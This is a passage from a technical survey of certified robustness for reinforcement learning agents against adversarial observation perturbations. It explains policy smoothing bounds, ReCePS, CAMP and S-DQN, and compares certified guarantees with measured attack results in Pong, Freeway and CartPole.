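Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1, a vote of 90% to 8% gives a radius of 0.13, and a vote of 51% to 49% gives 0.0025.

An earlier method, CROP, averages the Q-values instead of counting votes, so its radius depends on the range of Q-values that the network can produce. In an example by Sun, Gao and Weng, two actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3, and the radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5 but 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes, so it can overstate the radius if the network produces more extreme values outside those episodes.

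If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's per-state budget at every step, the victim takes the same actions as it would without an attack and earns the same return. But if the radius is too small at even one step, the victim may take a different action there and reach uncertified states. One could certify every possible continuation, but there are about a million of them after 20 uncertain steps with two possible actions each.

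The uncertain steps are often the least important ones. When the ball has just left the paddle in Pong, a tiny perturbation can change the agent's choice without doing any harm, but the guarantee for the return still fails. Such near-ties seem hard to avoid. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) recorded the smallest gap between the two highest Q-values over 10,000 games of CartPole, and it was zero for agents trained in the usual way, with or without noise.

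### Certifying the whole return

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by certifying the return directly and allowing individual actions to change. The victim adds Gaussian noise z_t to every observation before acting:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t + δ_t + z_t), where z_t ~ N(0, σ²I)

The attacker has an L2 budget B for the whole episode and must choose δ_t before the victim draws z_t. If the perturbations are small compared with σ, the noisy observations look much the same with and without an attack, so the victim must usually behave in much the same way.

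Researchers had already proved a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers, where the attacker only shifts the centre of a Gaussian distribution. In a game, the attacker can learn about the first noise sample from the victim's first action and choose the next perturbation accordingly. The noisy observations of the whole episode then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the old proof doesn't apply.

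Kumar, Levine and Feizi's proof extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart, to adaptive attackers. Among all events with probability p under one distribution, the lemma identifies the one with the lowest probability under the other. That event consists of the outcomes that are most likely under the first distribution relative to the second. Here the event is that the victim succeeds, for example by winning a point, and the distributions describe episodes without and with an attack.

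1. An attacker who makes random choices is no stronger than one who doesn't, because some fixed set of choices does at least as much harm as the average.
2. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget.
3. Suppose the attacker has perturbations left for steps j and j + 1 only. Gaussian noise is equally spread in all directions, so the worst-case probability depends on how far the perturbations shift its centre and not on the direction. The attacker could therefore apply the same total shift, √(‖δ_j‖² + ‖δ_{j+1}‖²), to one coordinate at step j and leave step j + 1 alone.
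4. Repeating this argument backwards through the episode moves the entire budget into one coordinate of the first observation.

The worst case is now a single Gaussian shifted by B, which gives

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

If the victim succeeds 95% of the time with noise alone and B = σ, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, and the guaranteed success rate under attack is Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. This guarantee falls quickly as the budget B grows.

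| Episode budget | 0 | 0.5σ | σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability of success | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

No better formula exists that uses only p, B and σ, as a one-step game shows. If the victim wins whenever its noisy reading is less than 1.645σ above the true value, it wins 95% of the time, and an attacker who raises the reading by σ reduces this to 74%. In a real game, attackers shouldn't necessarily put all their perturbation into the first step. In Pong, for example, the ball may be nowhere near the paddle then.

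For games with more than two possible scores, the same bound applies to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose the victim's return is at least 100 with probability 0.99 and reaches 200 with probability 0.9, giving an expected return of 189. With B = σ, the guaranteed probabilities are 0.91 and 0.61, and the guaranteed expected return is 152.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 noisy episodes, with 95% confidence. Even if a victim succeeds in all of them, p is only known to be at least about 0.9997. With that many episodes, no victim can be guaranteed a success rate of 50% or more for budgets above about 3.4σ.

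### From an episode budget to an average

The certificate covers every attack whose L2 norm over the episode is at most B, so the average perturbation it covers depends on how the attacker distributes that budget. In an episode of 200 steps with B = σ = 0.2, an attack that perturbs every step equally can have an average of up to 0.014, while one that perturbs a single step can have an average of at most 0.001. Only the smaller figure gives a guarantee for every attack with a given average. The L2 norm of a list of sizes is never greater than their sum, so an attack whose sizes add up to at most B is always covered. This gives

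b_cert = B/T

where T is the greatest possible length of the episode. An attacker with an average of 0.002 could put a perturbation of 0.4 into a single step, which exceeds the certified budget.

A per-state cap raises the guarantee because it rules out such concentrated attacks. If no perturbation is larger than ε and the average is b, the sum of the squared sizes is at most εbT. The certificate then covers every attack with

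b ≤ B² / (εT)

With a cap of 0.05, the guaranteed average in the example rises from 0.001 to 0.004.

### Results in Pong and CartPole

Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested policy smoothing on CartPole and on a one-point version of Pong that usually lasts about 100 steps. At larger perturbation budgets, the returns they could guarantee for smoothed agents were higher than those they measured for undefended agents under their own threshold attack. This comparison is demanding because the guarantees cover the worst case while the undefended agents faced only one attack, so the result shows that the certificates are useful in practice.

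The certificate failed for full games of Pong, where it guaranteed less than the undefended agent achieved under attack. The proof covers the worst case, in which a perturbation can ruin everything that follows. In Pong, one point has little influence on the next, so the attacker has to attack each point separately. If ruining one point takes an L2 budget of 1, ruining 25 points takes √25 = 5, although the average perturbation is the same. To certify a budget of 5, the victim would need about five times as much noise, and it cannot play well with that much.

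A victim can also earn a high certificate by ignoring what it observes. The original Atari games are deterministic, so a victim could memorize a winning sequence of moves and play it without using the screen, and no perturbation would affect it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi ruled this out by using versions in which the game sometimes repeats the victim's previous action at random.

### Is a tighter bound possible?

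*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean return without treating each score separately. It finds the lowest mean return among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the normal one. Distance is measured with f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but *ReCePS* converts it into an optimization over two numbers. It chooses these numbers using 1,000 noisy episodes and computes the bound from 10,000 more.

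Under an L2 budget, Mu and colleagues' guarantees were higher than those from policy smoothing, most clearly in Freeway, and the advantage shrank as σ grew. They argue that their worst case is at least as tight in theory, but the policy smoothing bound cannot be tightened here. A one-step game in which the return falls as the noisy reading rises can produce any distribution of returns, and an attack on that game reaches the policy smoothing bound for every score at once. A method that uses only sampled returns cannot distinguish Freeway from such a game with the same distribution of returns. The higher guarantees must therefore come from a different allowance for sampling error, a finer division of the scores, or a mistake.

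*ReCePS* also covers L1 budgets, which matter here because the L1 norm of all the perturbations together, divided by the number of steps, is the average perturbation in L1. It uses the total variation distance between episodes with and without an attack. The formula as printed gives a distance of 0.32 even when there is no attack. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, prove a correct version:

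distance ≤ 2Φ( B/(2σ) ) − 1

For B = σ, the success rate can fall by at most 38 percentage points, so a victim that normally succeeds 95% of the time is guaranteed to succeed at least 57% of the time. The policy smoothing certificate already covers the same attacks, because the L2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its L1 norm, and it gives a stronger guarantee of 74%.

### What the noise costs

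Smoothing adds noise to an agent's observations even when nobody is attacking it. Sun, Gao and Weng measured how much this hurts performance in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner by adding noise to the observations of four trained agents. One was an ordinary DQN agent, and the other three had been trained to resist perturbations. The table gives average scores without an attack, on a scale where an ordinary DQN agent scores 1.

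| Agent | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| SA-DQN | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.87 | 0.25 |

These agents were trained without the noise. Sun, Gao and Weng describe this as the usual practice, but Kumar, Levine and Feizi added noise during training, so the table probably exaggerates how much their method lowers scores. The drop was also much smaller for PPO agents controlling simulated robots. Noise lowered the scores of five such agents by at most 0.12 and slightly raised the score of a sixth.

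Sun, Gao and Weng's remedy for DQN, called S-DQN, removes the noise with a second network placed in front of the victim's own. This network learns to reconstruct the true image and preserve the Q-values. Three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.99 without an attack, so most of the loss was avoidable. They also had higher guaranteed returns than the earlier smoothed agents. The guarantees are for a percentile of the return instead of the mean. With B = σ, for example, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns with noise alone.

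### Training for a higher guarantee

Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, trains the victim to keep a wide gap between its two highest Q-values when observations are noisy. Widening the gap directly made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they train a reference network in the ordinary way and make the victim imitate its choices while widening the gap. The certificate is still the policy smoothing bound, so it remains valid even if the reasoning behind the training is wrong.

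CAMP raised the guaranteed return in all five environments that Wang and colleagues tested. The largest gain was in a version of CartPole where the victim observes the last five states. With σ = 0.4, the guaranteed return doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in the Atari games were smaller. CAMP took about twice as long to train as the usual method in most tasks. For one-point Pong, it took 28 GPU hours instead of 13.

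Training with CAMP had little effect on performance without noise. In the five-state CartPole, CAMP earned 195.8 out of 200, compared with 199.5 for the usual method, and the two were practically equal in Pong and Freeway. These agents trained and played without noise, so the differences reflect only the reward lost by widening the gap and exclude any loss from noise.

Li, Panda and Xiang instead train victims to avoid risk. They replace the expected return with

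(1/β) ln E[ exp(βR) ]

where R is the return and β is negative. This measure penalizes variation. With β = −0.2, a victim that always earns 5 scores 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores only 2.8. They extend the *ReCePS* method to guarantee this measure as well as the ordinary mean.

Moderately cautious victims generally had higher guarantees at larger budgets, even when the guarantee concerned the ordinary mean. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the guarantees rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A simpler task, in which the agent decides when to repair a machine, may show why. An early repair costs 2, and a repair after a breakdown costs 5. A cautious agent repairs sooner, so a reading that makes the machine look slightly healthier than it is will seldom lead to a breakdown. An overly cautious agent pays for too many repairs, even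 when no one attacks it.

Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker perturbs only the first state. The adaptive lemma does not need this assumption for an L2 budget. The lemma limits how much an attack can lower the probability of reaching any given return, so it also gives a guarantee for any measure that rises with the return.

### The gap between guarantees and attacks

Kumar, Levine and Feizi adapted their attack to smoothed agents and found that the agents' returns stayed well above the level their certificates guaranteed. They could not tell whether the guaranteed level was too low or the attack was too weak.

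In the Atari games, Wang and colleagues used noise of at most σ = 0.1, for which 10,000 episodes can't guarantee a 50% success rate beyond an L2 budget of about 0.34. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single shade nearly uses this up, with a norm of 0.33. Yet an S-DQN agent scored 18.4 in full games of Pong when Sun, Gao and Weng allowed changes of about 13 shades in every frame.

Part of the gap is due to weak attacks. A smoothed victim acts on one random draw of noise, which the attacker can't predict. Kumar, Levine and Feizi optimized each perturbation over 128 simulated draws, but a perturbation that works on average may fail on the actual draw. Attacks that ignore the noise do even worse. In Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered an S-DQN agent's score only from 34.0 to 32.0, while a version by Sun, Gao and Weng that added noise during the search lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner,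 the scores under the two attacks were 17,740 and 0. Wang and colleagues also say that their PGD attack uses its perturbation budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most harm.

The certificates are also pessimistic, because they must hold for every game with the same returns. A tighter certificate would have to use facts about the particular game. Suppose Pong consisted of 25 independent points, each of which the victim wins with probability 0.95 under noise alone. If B = σ for the whole game, the attacker does the most damage by using σ/5 on each point. The victim is then guaranteed a Φ(1.645 − 0.2), or 0.93, chance of winning each point, so the attacker can take away less than one point in total. Real points aren't fully independent, and proving how weakly they depend on each other would require access to the game's rules or a reliable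 model of them.

### Why the original agent has no such guarantee

The certificate applies only to the smoothed agent, which adds noise, and not to the original agent, even though both use the same network. Suppose a victim makes a fatal mistake whenever its reading is between 0.009 and 0.011 above the true value, and otherwise always succeeds. With noise of σ = 0.1, the reading falls in this range less than 1% of the time. The smoothed victim therefore succeeds with probability 0.992, and the certificate guarantees a success probability of at least 0.99 against a perturbation of 0.01. Without noise, the same perturbation makes the victim fail every time.

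Certificates for individual actions can apply to the original network. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper can certify that an agent's action stays the same within a per-state budget, but one step without a certificate is enough to lose the guarantee for the return. Lütjens, Everett and How's CARRL computes the lowest Q-value that each action could have within a given distance of the observation. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value is highest, as Li, Panda and Xiang explain, so CARRL also changes the policy it protects. None of the whole-return certificates described here gives a lower limit on b*(g) for the undefended Pong agents that PA-AD and the learned timing attacks reduced to −21.
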